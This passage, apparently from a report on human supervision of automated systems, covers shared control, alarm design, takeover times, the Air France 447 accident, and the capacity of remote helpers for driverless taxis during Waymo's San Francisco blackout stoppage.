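The case still shows designers of shared control what can happen when two controllers affect the same movement and neither responds to the other's intent. The pilots had to infer the computer's action from the aircraft's behaviour, which the first axiom is meant to prevent. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column.

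### What learned and generative models change

Older shared control systems usually start with a short list of goals or a fixed path. Generative models, which learn from examples to produce new text, images or movements, can work with a wider range of instructions and tasks. In Hagenow and colleagues' sample, which ends in 2024, only three of the 195 papers used large language models, all from the sample's final year. Their separate survey of newer work describes several ways to use generative models.

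One use is to infer intent from language. If a person says "pour the tea, but leave room for milk", the robot doesn't have to guess the goal from the first few centimetres of joystick movement. Language can also determine what the joystick does. A robot arm may have seven joints and the joystick only two directions, so a learned model translates each push into a coordinated movement of the whole arm. During pouring, for example, one direction might tilt the cup. In some systems, a language model switches between different translations of the joystick's movements.

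Changing what the joystick controls during a task reduces effort but makes the joystick harder to predict. If pushing left moves the arm at one moment and tilts the cup at the next, the user needs to know about the change before she pushes. Language is also a poor way to make quick corrections, because the tea may have spilled by the time someone has said "a little to the left". It is better suited to setting goals and plans, while a joystick or direct force is better for the final movement.

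Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into plausible actions, offer another way to mix the person's input with the computer's. In one method, the software adds some noise to the person's command and the model then removes it, which moves the command towards actions the model learned from demonstrations. The amount of noise plays a similar role to α. With only a little noise, the result stays close to the person's command, and adding more gives the model more influence.

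Such a model can represent passing a branch on the left or on the right as separate options, so it is less likely to average them. It still can't determine which side the person prefers. Hagenow and colleagues describe a method in which the user nudges the robot, or sketches a path, to steer the model towards one of the movements it has learned. This comes close to sharing a decision, since the model supplies workable options and the person influences which one the robot carries out.

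The models remain unreliable in unfamiliar settings, and it is hard to measure when a situation exceeds their abilities. This is a serious problem for any rule that sets α from confidence. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in situations where it is right only 70% of the time. The rule gives the person 5% of the control when she should have 30%, just when she most needs to correct the machine. Hagenow and colleagues want future models to include calibrated confidence and a built-in way to request help. Until developers can show that the confidence is accurate, a designer can cap the computer's share and let the person override it with an ordinary hand movement.

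## Setting up supervisory control

Unlike a driver who shares the steering with a computer, a supervisor doesn't have her hands on the controls when the computer makes a mistake. How well she catches the mistake and takes over depends largely on choices that she and the designers made beforehand. In the simplest case, one supervisor oversees one automated process. For example, an operator at a waterworks might oversee a program that reads a sensor and adjusts the pump that adds chlorine to drinking water. Too little chlorine lets germs survive, and far too much makes the water harmful to drink.

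### Five roles

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five roles: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979), a report on a supervised robot arm, contains an early version in which the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, corrects and trusts the subordinate to do as directed. Sheridan's later list ends with learning instead of trust, which seems an improvement because a supervisor who learns from results has a better basis for deciding how much to trust.

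| Role | What the operator decides | What the computer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The target chlorine level, the acceptable range, and what should happen if the sensor fails | Nothing, though it can simulate the effect of a proposed target |
| Teach | How to express the plan as settings, limits and stopping conditions | How to turn the settings into pump speeds |
| Monitor | Which readings to check, how often, and whether they make sense | When to sound an alarm, following rules that people set earlier |
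| Intervene | Whether to change the target, stop the pump or dose by hand | Whether to ask for help, and how to hand over without a sudden jump in the dose |
| Learn | What to change in the plan after reviewing the records | What to record, and sometimes which new settings to suggest |

Teaching is difficult because the supervisor has to foresee what could go wrong. The MIT arm that took nuts off bolts also had a program for putting bolts on, which recognised three outcomes. If the turning force rose too high during the first turn, the bolt was cross-threaded. If the arm could then pull away with little resistance, the threads had not caught. Otherwise, the arm kept turning until the bolt was tight. A bolt that snapped would probably also offer little resistance, so the program would report that the threads had not caught, and the supervisor would have to find the real cause herself.

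*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a workshop where nine experts concluded that supervision reduces manual work but leaves the system vulnerable to errors in human decisions. An operator might, for example, give the chlorine program the wrong target. The program will then accurately hold chlorine at the wrong level, and no alarm will sound if the operator set the alarm limits around the same mistake.

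### Moving, then waiting

Before proposing supervisory control with Sheridan, Ferrell tested how a signal delay affects manual control. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) found that most operators spontaneously made a move, then stopped and waited to see the result before making another. They did this so consistently that he could use data collected without a delay to predict how long a task would take with one.

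Ferrell's device could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the work with a full robot arm that copied the movements of the operator's hand. To delay the picture, he ran one tape through two video recorders, so that the second played back what the first had recorded 3.5 seconds earlier. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg, in 360 trials with and without the delay. All three dealt with the delay by moving and then waiting, though nobody had told them how to handle it.

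Completion time rose in proportion to the number of waits. A task that takes 10 seconds without delay but requires eight waits of 3.5 seconds will take about 38 seconds. Precise positioning suffered most because it required many small moves. Waiting also caused errors. Even breathing could shift the operator's hand during a pause, and operators sometimes pressed the arm against the table without realising because they could not feel the contact.

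Later researchers saw the same behaviour in a study of remote surgery with delays of up to 2.5 seconds, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*. They had to impose a time limit and a set pace to stop people from pausing.

Under supervisory control, the operator can send a whole instruction, such as "put the peg in the hole". A computer next to the arm makes the small corrections without delay, so she waits once instead of eight times. Sheridan also describes a display that predicts the arm's movement and draws it over the delayed picture as a stick figure. This saves several waits, but the prediction can't include an obstacle that is missing from the computer's model.

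### Testing a supervised arm

Brooks and Sheridan wanted to know whether supervision would help even without a delay. They compared it with four manual methods on six tasks typical of undersea work. In two of these, the arm copied the operator's movement of a handle, and in one of those two she could also feel the forces on the arm. The other two methods used a joystick or a set of switches to control the arm's speed. The comparison took 680 runs.

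| Task | Manual methods faster than supervision | Errors under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a tool | Handle with force feedback | Fewer, but only slightly fewer than with the force-feedback handle |
| Return a tool | Handle with force feedback | Fewer, except in comparison with the force-feedback handle |
| Remove a nut | Handle with force feedback | Fewer |
| Sort 13 blocks into buckets | Both handles | Fewer |
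| Open or close a valve | None with one camera view, but the easier methods with two | Fewer |
| Dig up simulated soil | Both handles | None |

Supervision was therefore a clear improvement on joysticks and switches, but not on a good handle. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, explain that the computer needed time to calculate and followed rigid paths, while people blended one movement into the next. Supervision also introduced a new error. During the sorting task, operators sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the arm carried the block to the wrong bucket.

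Untrained operators gained more from supervision than trained ones, which makes sense because the computer's part of the task took the same time for both groups. People also complained of fatigue and boredom in the manual runs and needed rests, whereas the supervised runs followed one another without a break. The researchers had not set out to measure this and noticed it only afterwards.

The results probably make supervision look faster than it is, because the operators used programs that already existed and the times leave out the work of teaching the computer. For a task that someone does once, writing the program could take longer than doing the job by hand. The researchers calculated the nut and valve times under supervision by adding the computer's fixed running time to the time people took to find the nut or valve. Only one person, Brooks himself, did the valve and digging tasks.

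In a smaller experiment in the same report, two people watched the arm move along an unpredictable path and took control if it entered a marked circle. They then had to steer it quickly around an imaginary wall. With the joystick, their average distance from the best path peaked just after the takeover and again at the corner, reaching 7.2 inches for one person and 3.5 for the other. These errors were too large for a mechanical jolt to explain, so the researchers attributed them partly to reaction time. With the handle, both people finished about two seconds sooner than with the joystick.

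The handle was also usually in a different position from the arm at the moment of takeover. It would have been dangerous for the arm to jump to match the handle, so the software removed the difference gradually. Similarly, when the operator switches the chlorine program to manual dosing, the pump should start from its current speed rather than the manual dial's last setting.

### How often to check

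Checking too often wastes the operator's time, and checking too rarely lets faults continue. Suppose each check costs c, faults occur at an average rate of λ per hour, and each hour of an undetected fault costs k. If she checks every T hours, a fault will last T/2 hours on average before she finds it, so the total cost per hour is

c/T + λkT/2

The total time spent on checks and extra work is lowest when T = √(2c/λk). Suppose a check takes her 2 minutes, a fault occurs once every 100 hours, and each hour of an undetected fault creates 100 minutes of extra work. Then she should check every 2 hours, which brings the total to an average of 2 minutes per hour. Checking every hour or every four hours would raise it only to 2.5 minutes per hour, so the interval doesn't have to be exact.

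Safety sets a stricter limit on the time between checks. If badly dosed water reaches the first customers after 60 minutes, and the operator needs 20 minutes to find the fault and divert the water, she has to check at least every 40 minutes, even if the formula gives a longer interval. If she had several processes to watch, she would have to fit all their checks into those 40 minutes.

People are poor at watching continuously for rare events. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated watching a radar screen by having people watch a pointer for occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A short check at a set time, with specific readings to compare, is more realistic than telling someone to keep watching the screen. The check should include the alarm, which could also fail without warning, as FirstEnergy's did.

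### What to display

The display should show how much the program is compensating and how close it is to its limits, as well as the result, because the reading the operator cares about most can stay normal while a fault gets worse. Suppose chlorine is leaking from a pipe before it reaches the water. The program speeds up the pump to compensate, so the chlorine level stays on target until the pump can go no faster, and by then the leak may be serious.

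The operator also needs to know what the program is set to do. *The Human Role in Advanced Manufacturing Systems* describes pilots overwhelmed by the number of modes in their flight management systems. It also describes operators of a plastics moulding machine whose fairly easy job became difficult when engineers gave them colour graphics and a keyboard. More information doesn't help if the operator has to search through it to find the active mode.

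There is some evidence that continuous information about limits helps. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee (2007) gave drivers in a simulator a display that continuously showed how well the cruise control was responding to the car ahead. Drivers relied on the system more appropriately with the display. Seppelt and Lee suggest such a display as an alternative to warning drivers only when a crash is imminent.

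### When to sound an alarm

An alarm lets the operator do other work between checks, but even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the time. Suppose the chlorine program tests for a fault every six minutes, and there is a fault in 1 of every 1,000 tests. The alarm detects 99% of faults and goes off by mistake in 1% of the tests when nothing is wrong. In 100,000 tests:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
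|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. The operator would hear two or three alarms a day and find a real fault about once every four days. The alarm is still useful, because it raises the probability of a fault from 0.1% to 9%, but she will learn from experience that most alarms are false.

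*Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (James Bliss and colleagues, 1995) found that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms turn out to be true. The study didn't test an alarm as unreliable as this one, but if the pattern held, the operator would ignore about nine alarms in ten, including most of the real ones.

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% would hardly help, since the share of alarms that are real would stay at about 9%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to about 50%. Another option is to sound the alarm only after two positive tests in a row. If the errors are independent, about 91% of alarms will then be real, but they will come six minutes later and the system will miss about twice as many faults. The errors won't be independent if a dirty sensor causes them, because it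 will give the same wrong reading both times. A second sensor of a different type would be a better check.

A single fault can also set off many alarms. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Each alarm may have been accurate, but the operators could not read them all, let alone act on them. Designers can prevent some of this overload by grouping alarms that have a common cause and by using alarms only for events that require the operator to act.

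### Consent or veto

When the program finds a fault, it can wait for the operator's consent (level 5 on the ten-level scale) or act unless she objects (level 6). A rough calculation can help designers choose between them.

Suppose the program wants to shut off the chlorine pump. Let p be the probability that this is a mistake, H the harm of a mistaken shutdown and D the harm of failing to shut down when it is necessary. If the operator doesn't respond, the expected harm is pH under a veto, since the program goes ahead, and (1 − p)D under consent, since it does not. Consent is therefore better when

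pH > (1 − p)D

If the program is wrong 5% of the time, consent is better only when a mistaken shutdown does more than 19 times as much harm as a missed one. This is possible at a waterworks, because water without chlorine can carry disease to a whole town, while water with slightly too much may only taste bad.

The formula assumes that the operator responds as often and as carefully under both arrangements, which is unlikely. If the program asks for consent 50 times a day and is nearly always right, she may approve without looking. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter (2000) found in *Automation Management Strategies* that airline pilots generally preferred to give consent, but were more willing to let the computer act first when they were busy or short of time. This preference is reasonable, but those are also the conditions in which a pilot is least likely to notice a bad action in time to veto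 it.

A veto is useful only if the operator can use it within the time margin. Otherwise, the computer has to act at once and offer a way to undo the action. Often it can do something harmless while it waits for the operator to decide. For example, the chlorine program could immediately reduce the dose to the bottom of the acceptable range and ask for consent to shut off the pump completely.

### Bainbridge's ironies

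All these choices depend on a supervisor who can still do the job when she steps in. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation undermines this ability. Designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which are the hardest ones.

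Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may no longer be an expert when she has to take over. She also needs to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over from a computer during an emergency gets no such preparation. And if the computer makes decisions because it can process more information than a person, she can't really check whether those decisions are right, only whether the results look acceptable.

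Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that is too risky, practise on a simulator.

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested part of her argument with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls were mostly intact, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising an instrument failure. Practising only how to hold the aircraft steady would therefore miss the skills that fade most.

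Bainbridge's argument covers what happens when automation fails, and it doesn't show that people would be safer without automation. A chlorine program that prevents a hundred small dosing errors a year may be worth having even if it makes the operator worse at handling the one serious failure. To weigh the benefit against the harm, a designer needs to know how much worse the operator becomes.

### Evidence on being out of the loop

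Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions for a car journey under five arrangements, from no computer help to a program that decided everything. The program then failed, and people had to decide alone. Those who had worked with full automation took longer over their first decisions than those who had worked manually. They had also understood the situation less well before the failure, although they had noticed the basic facts about as well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was probably the change from making decisions to passively watching the program make them. If so, a better display would solve only part of the problem.

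In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload generally fell, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when the computer moved from analysing information to selecting actions, so designers have reason to be especially careful at that point. The meta-analysis compared the direction and statistical significance of the effects, not their size, so a waterworks can't use it to estimate how many extra minutes its operator would need after a failure.

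The pattern may also not hold outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning tested it with professional operators in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Professionals have years of knowledge about their plant and work in teams, both of which may protect them. But such studies can include only a few crews, so they could miss a moderate effect. The safest reading is that more automation can leave people less prepared, but the level of automation alone is a poor predictor of how they will cope in a particular control room.

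### How long a takeover takes

Most of the research on takeovers comes from driving simulators. Bo Zhang and colleagues gathered 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). On average, drivers took about 2.7 seconds to respond to a request or a critical event, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 75 metres in that time. The averages in individual experiments ranged from less than a second to almost 20 seconds.

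Drivers took longer to take control if they were holding a phone or tablet or looking at something other than the road. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, and faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. That last result suggests many experiments underestimate the time drivers need in ordinary driving, when they aren't expecting a takeover.

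Drivers also responded faster when the situation was more urgent, so a short takeover time can mean that the driver had no choice rather than that she was ready. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2017) asked 26 drivers to take over without any emergency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

Drivers also need time to regain control of the car after they touch the wheel. In *Transition to Manual*, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after automation handed control back. A designer who plans for the 2.7-second average would leave out most of that time and give slower drivers too little time even to take the wheel. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of times widened as the average increased, so designers need to pay particular attention to the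 slowest drivers in situations where drivers are slow on average.

Bradley Weaver and Patricia DeLucia's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (2022) covers 51 experiments and examines how well people took over as well as how fast. Doing another task beforehand made takeovers worse, especially if the task used the same abilities as driving, such as vision. There was weak evidence that having less time also made them worse. Extra information given during the takeover did not measurably help, perhaps because drivers had no time to use it. This fits with Seppelt and Lee's approach of showing the automation's limits continuously, so that drivers have the information before they need it.

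### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot with 228 people on board. The main source for this account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. Times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 02:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit to rest. Two copilots remain. |
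| About 02:08 | The crew turn slightly left, probably to avoid bad weather on the radar. |
| 02:10:05 | The measured airspeeds become inconsistent, probably because ice crystals have blocked the speed probes. The autopilot disconnects. |
| 02:10:51 | A continuous stall warning begins. |
| About 02:11:40 | The captain returns. The aircraft has already stalled. |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. Everyone on board dies. |

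The captain's display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds, and the standby instrument for 54. The aircraft was flying level, and the pilots could probably have kept it level by holding the nose angle and engine power roughly constant until the readings recovered. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was based on this approach.

The pilots had to take over several jobs from the automation at once. The copilot at the controls had to hold the aircraft's path by hand at 35,000 feet, where the aircraft responds sensitively in the thin air. The computer stopped adjusting the engine power. The flight controls also switched to alternate law, a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. A stall occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. In normal flight, a pilot could pull this aircraft's stick all the way back without stalling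 it.

The pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, losing speed. The crew could see their altitude, rate of climb and the angle of the nose, but not the angle at which the wing met the air, which would have shown the stall directly. No message stated that the airspeed readings differed. The screens listed the systems that had stopped working, but the crew had to work out the common cause. At times, guidance bars also reappeared on the display, indicating that the pilot should raise the nose.

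The continuous stall warning lasted 54 seconds, as AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes, and neither copilot mentioned it. The warning later became misleading because it depended on valid speed readings, which the computer rejected when the measured speed became very low. It stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

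The crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the disconnection and the impact, but only 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. In that time, they had to recover from their surprise, recognise the problem, remember the procedure and fly by hand. According to BEA, the copilots had received no training in manual flying or unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The captain, who had the most experience, returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and had to interpret a situation he had not seen begin.

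The accident closely matches Bainbridge's description, but automation doesn't fully explain it. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and continued safely. BEA's list of causes includes the pilot's inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to identify the stall. These explanations are compatible, because an arrangement that most crews can handle may still fail too often if it gives an unprepared crew less than a minute to respond.

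### What changed afterwards

The quickest remedy was to prevent the disturbance. Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes were prone to icing and had begun fitting new ones two days before the accident. EASA had earlier decided not to require the change. After the accident, it ordered airlines to replace the type of probe the aircraft had carried.

BEA made 41 recommendations, many about training. Manufacturers and regulators revised the stall procedure so that pilots lower the nose first, instead of focusing on engine power and on keeping altitude. Since 2019, the United States has required airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls in a simulator, under a rule that also responded to a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York. European regulators introduced training in preventing and recovering from loss of control. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration also urged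 airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions, much as Bainbridge had suggested thirty years earlier.

Practice helps only if it resembles the real event. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and colleagues found that 18 airline pilots responded quickly to stalls and other emergencies when these were presented as they had been in training. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, the pilots' responses were slower and varied much more. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues found that pilots who had practised with varied and unpredictable faults handled a surprise better than those who had practised with predictable ones.

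Design has changed less uniformly. Some newer airliners, including the Boeing 787, can calculate a substitute airspeed from the wing's angle to the air when the probes fail, so the crew has a usable number during the first minute, when they have the least time to work one out. BEA also asked regulators to consider requiring a direct display of that angle, which would let pilots recognise a stall without relying on airspeed or on a warning that can stop.

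## Supervising many machines at once

The waterworks operator needs two minutes to check the chlorine program and has to check it at least every 40 minutes. If nothing went wrong, she could look after 20 waterworks. But finding a fault and diverting the water takes her 20 minutes, and ten other checks fall due in that time. How many machines to give one person depends on how much attention they need on an ordinary day and on what happens to the others when one needs more.

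### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can run effectively the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably after the person turns to something else. Interaction time is how long she needs to get it working acceptably again. Then

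fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot runs for 10 minutes on its own and then needs 30 seconds of attention. The fan-out is 600/30 + 1 = 21, because the supervisor has time to attend to 20 other robots while one runs alone. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a tabletop display for controlling drones.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. If the robots drive at half the speed, they may run for 20 minutes between interactions, which raises the fan-out from 21 to 41. But the 41 robots together do about as much work as the 21 did at full speed.

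Olsen and Goodrich also give reasons why the number of robots one person can supervise may be lower than the formula predicts. Each extra robot gives the supervisor more to remember, so each interaction takes longer. Robots also get in each other's way, and a third robot doesn't help in a search for two targets. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises an experiment by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight.

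The formula also assigns the supervisor 21 robots, which would keep her busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people did markedly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit, she could supervise 14 robots.

### Waiting and noticing

Cummings and Mitchell's main objection to the formula is that it assumes the supervisor responds at once. In practice, a machine may wait because she is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. They add this waiting time to the interaction time:

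fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each delivery robot waits 30 seconds on average, the fan-out drops from 21 to 600/60 + 1 = 11.

They measured the waits by having 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Everyone did one 30-minute session with seven changes of plan and another with 13. Three people used a plain table of the schedule, three a graphical timeline, and three a timeline with recommendations for avoiding busy periods. For the other three people, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless they vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

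| What the drone was waiting for | Average time |
|---|---|
| The supervisor to solve its problem, once she had turned to it | 81.5 seconds |
| The supervisor to finish with another drone | 35.0 seconds |
| The supervisor to notice that it needed her | 263.7 seconds |

Failing to notice that a machine needed attention accounted for 63% of the total waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In the harder session, including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The estimate fell by 36% even under the veto arrangement, which left people the least to do.

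The recommendations backfired because people who received them spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and they could not properly control even the four they had.

The percentages are rough because there were only three people per display, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. Cummings and Mitchell also present the corrected formula as an upper limit, not a prediction. The more useful result is how long problems went unnoticed, a delay that timing only the interactions would have missed. An alert from the machine can shorten this delay if the machine detects that it needs help.

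### When every machine asks at once

Driverless taxis send such alerts to remote helpers when the software has low confidence in what to do next. The helpers are employees who can view the car's camera feeds. Suppose 2,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. That makes 60,000 seconds of work per hour, which keeps 60,000/3,600, or about 17, helpers busy on average.

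The company needs a few more than 17 helpers, because some requests will arrive close together by chance. Twenty-one looks comfortable, since standard queueing theory predicts that fewer than one request in four would have to wait and that the average wait would be under two seconds.

If a power cut or a snowstorm makes every car request help every six minutes, the work increases tenfold and the company needs about 167 helpers. Its 21 helpers can answer only 42 of the 333 requests that arrive each minute.

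A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but by then most of the fleet is in it. The helpers can answer 42 requests a minute, which is about what 250 moving cars would generate. The other 1,750 cars would be standing still, and each request would mean a wait of about 40 minutes. More than 1,400 cars would stop within the first ten minutes, probably before the company could bring in more staff.

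The estimate is too optimistic because it treats the requests as independent. The cars run the same software, so the same conditions trigger requests from all of them at once, and they depend on the same helpers. Stopped cars also block streets, which can cause other cars to request help.

### The San Francisco stoppage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

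Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software also sends a helper a request to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator and from the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

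| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable problems with them. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service. |
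| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day. |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the system often worked. But Waymo also recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. If only 829 cars were in the area, some must have stopped more than once, so KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) was wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and after over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars.

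The city logged 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One city transit vehicle was stuck for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city admits that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that its staff were too busy to record every incident.

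Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right. It is reasonable for one car to stop and request a check when a helper is free. But the check required consent (level 5 on the ten-level scale), so a car that got no response stayed where it was, which can block an ambulance if the car is at a junction.

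Waymo has since added an alert for its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers.

These changes mainly address power cuts. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in traffic after a fireworks show on 4 July 2026, and that several ran out of battery. Once again, many cars had the same problem in the same place at the same time, though this time the signals were not the cause.

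### Seventy helpers and 3,000 cars

Waymo last disclosed its ratio of vehicles to helpers on 17 February 2026. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per helper. The fleet has since grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 vehicles, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). If there were still 70 helpers on duty, each would have about 57 to 64 vehicles.

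The ratio alone can't show whether 70 is enough, because that also depends on how often the cars request help and how long each request takes to answer. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by US Senator Markey's staff, seven driverless vehicle companies, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often their helpers step in.

Without those figures, the San Francisco backlog is hard to explain. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second confirmation, the total would have been about 58 hours of work, which 70 helpers could have finished in 50 minutes. The requests may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, few helpers may have been free, or cars may have sent several requests at one junction. Poor phone connections are another possible cause. Soon after the outage, a Waymo spokesperson mentioned its effect on local connectivity, according to LightSource's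 *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, but in its later account to the regulator the company blamed the volume of requests.

Waymo's helpers answer questions but don't drive the cars. The software decides whether to use their answers and keeps control of the steering and brakes. In rare cases, some American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, but Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that this had happened only in training. Tesla lets its helpers drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

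Unlike a full supervisor, the helpers also don't watch the cars continuously. This lets a few dozen people serve thousands of vehicles, but they are unlikely to notice a mistake that the software hasn't detected.

A helper's advice can still determine what a car does. The companies told the senator's office that their cars would reject dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a helper gave the car incorrect information.

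### Four remedies and what they cost

The table applies each remedy to the invented fleet of 2,000 cars, which has 21 helpers and suddenly generates ten times the usual number of requests.

| Remedy | Helpers needed to keep up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spare staff | About 167 | Nearly 150 people with little to do on most days |
| A safe default that settles nine requests in ten | About 17 | Nobody checks the car's decision in those cases |
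| Grouped approvals, each taking 3 minutes and covering 20 cars | About 50 | One wrong approval affects 20 cars |
| A priority queue | Still about 167, but urgent requests go first | Everyone else waits longer |

Spare staff are the most flexible remedy, because people can deal with trouble that nobody planned for. But they have to be on duty already, since most of the fleet stops within ten minutes. A company could share helpers between cities, but this fails if two cities have an emergency on the same day. It could also train office staff to help, but they would get little practice and would do the job only on the hardest days.

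A safe default reduces the work most, but it has to be safe where the car stops. At a dark signal, the software could wait 20 seconds for an answer and then proceed as at any four-way stop if it detects nothing in the way, so a helper could veto the move but wouldn't have to approve it. However, the software might miss a pedestrian whom a helper would have seen. Several companies' cars pull over if they can't reach a helper in time, but as the senator's report points out, this assumes that the car can get to the side of the road without help. Many cars could not do so in the traffic on 4 July.

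With grouped approvals, a helper might decide that all cars in one district should treat dark signals as four-way stops until 8 pm. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding swarms of robots, explains that sending one command to many machines reduces the interaction time for each and so raises the fan-out. The helper has to check that the cases are alike. In San Francisco, police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, where the four-way-stop rule would have been wrong. An approval should therefore list its exceptions and expire automatically.

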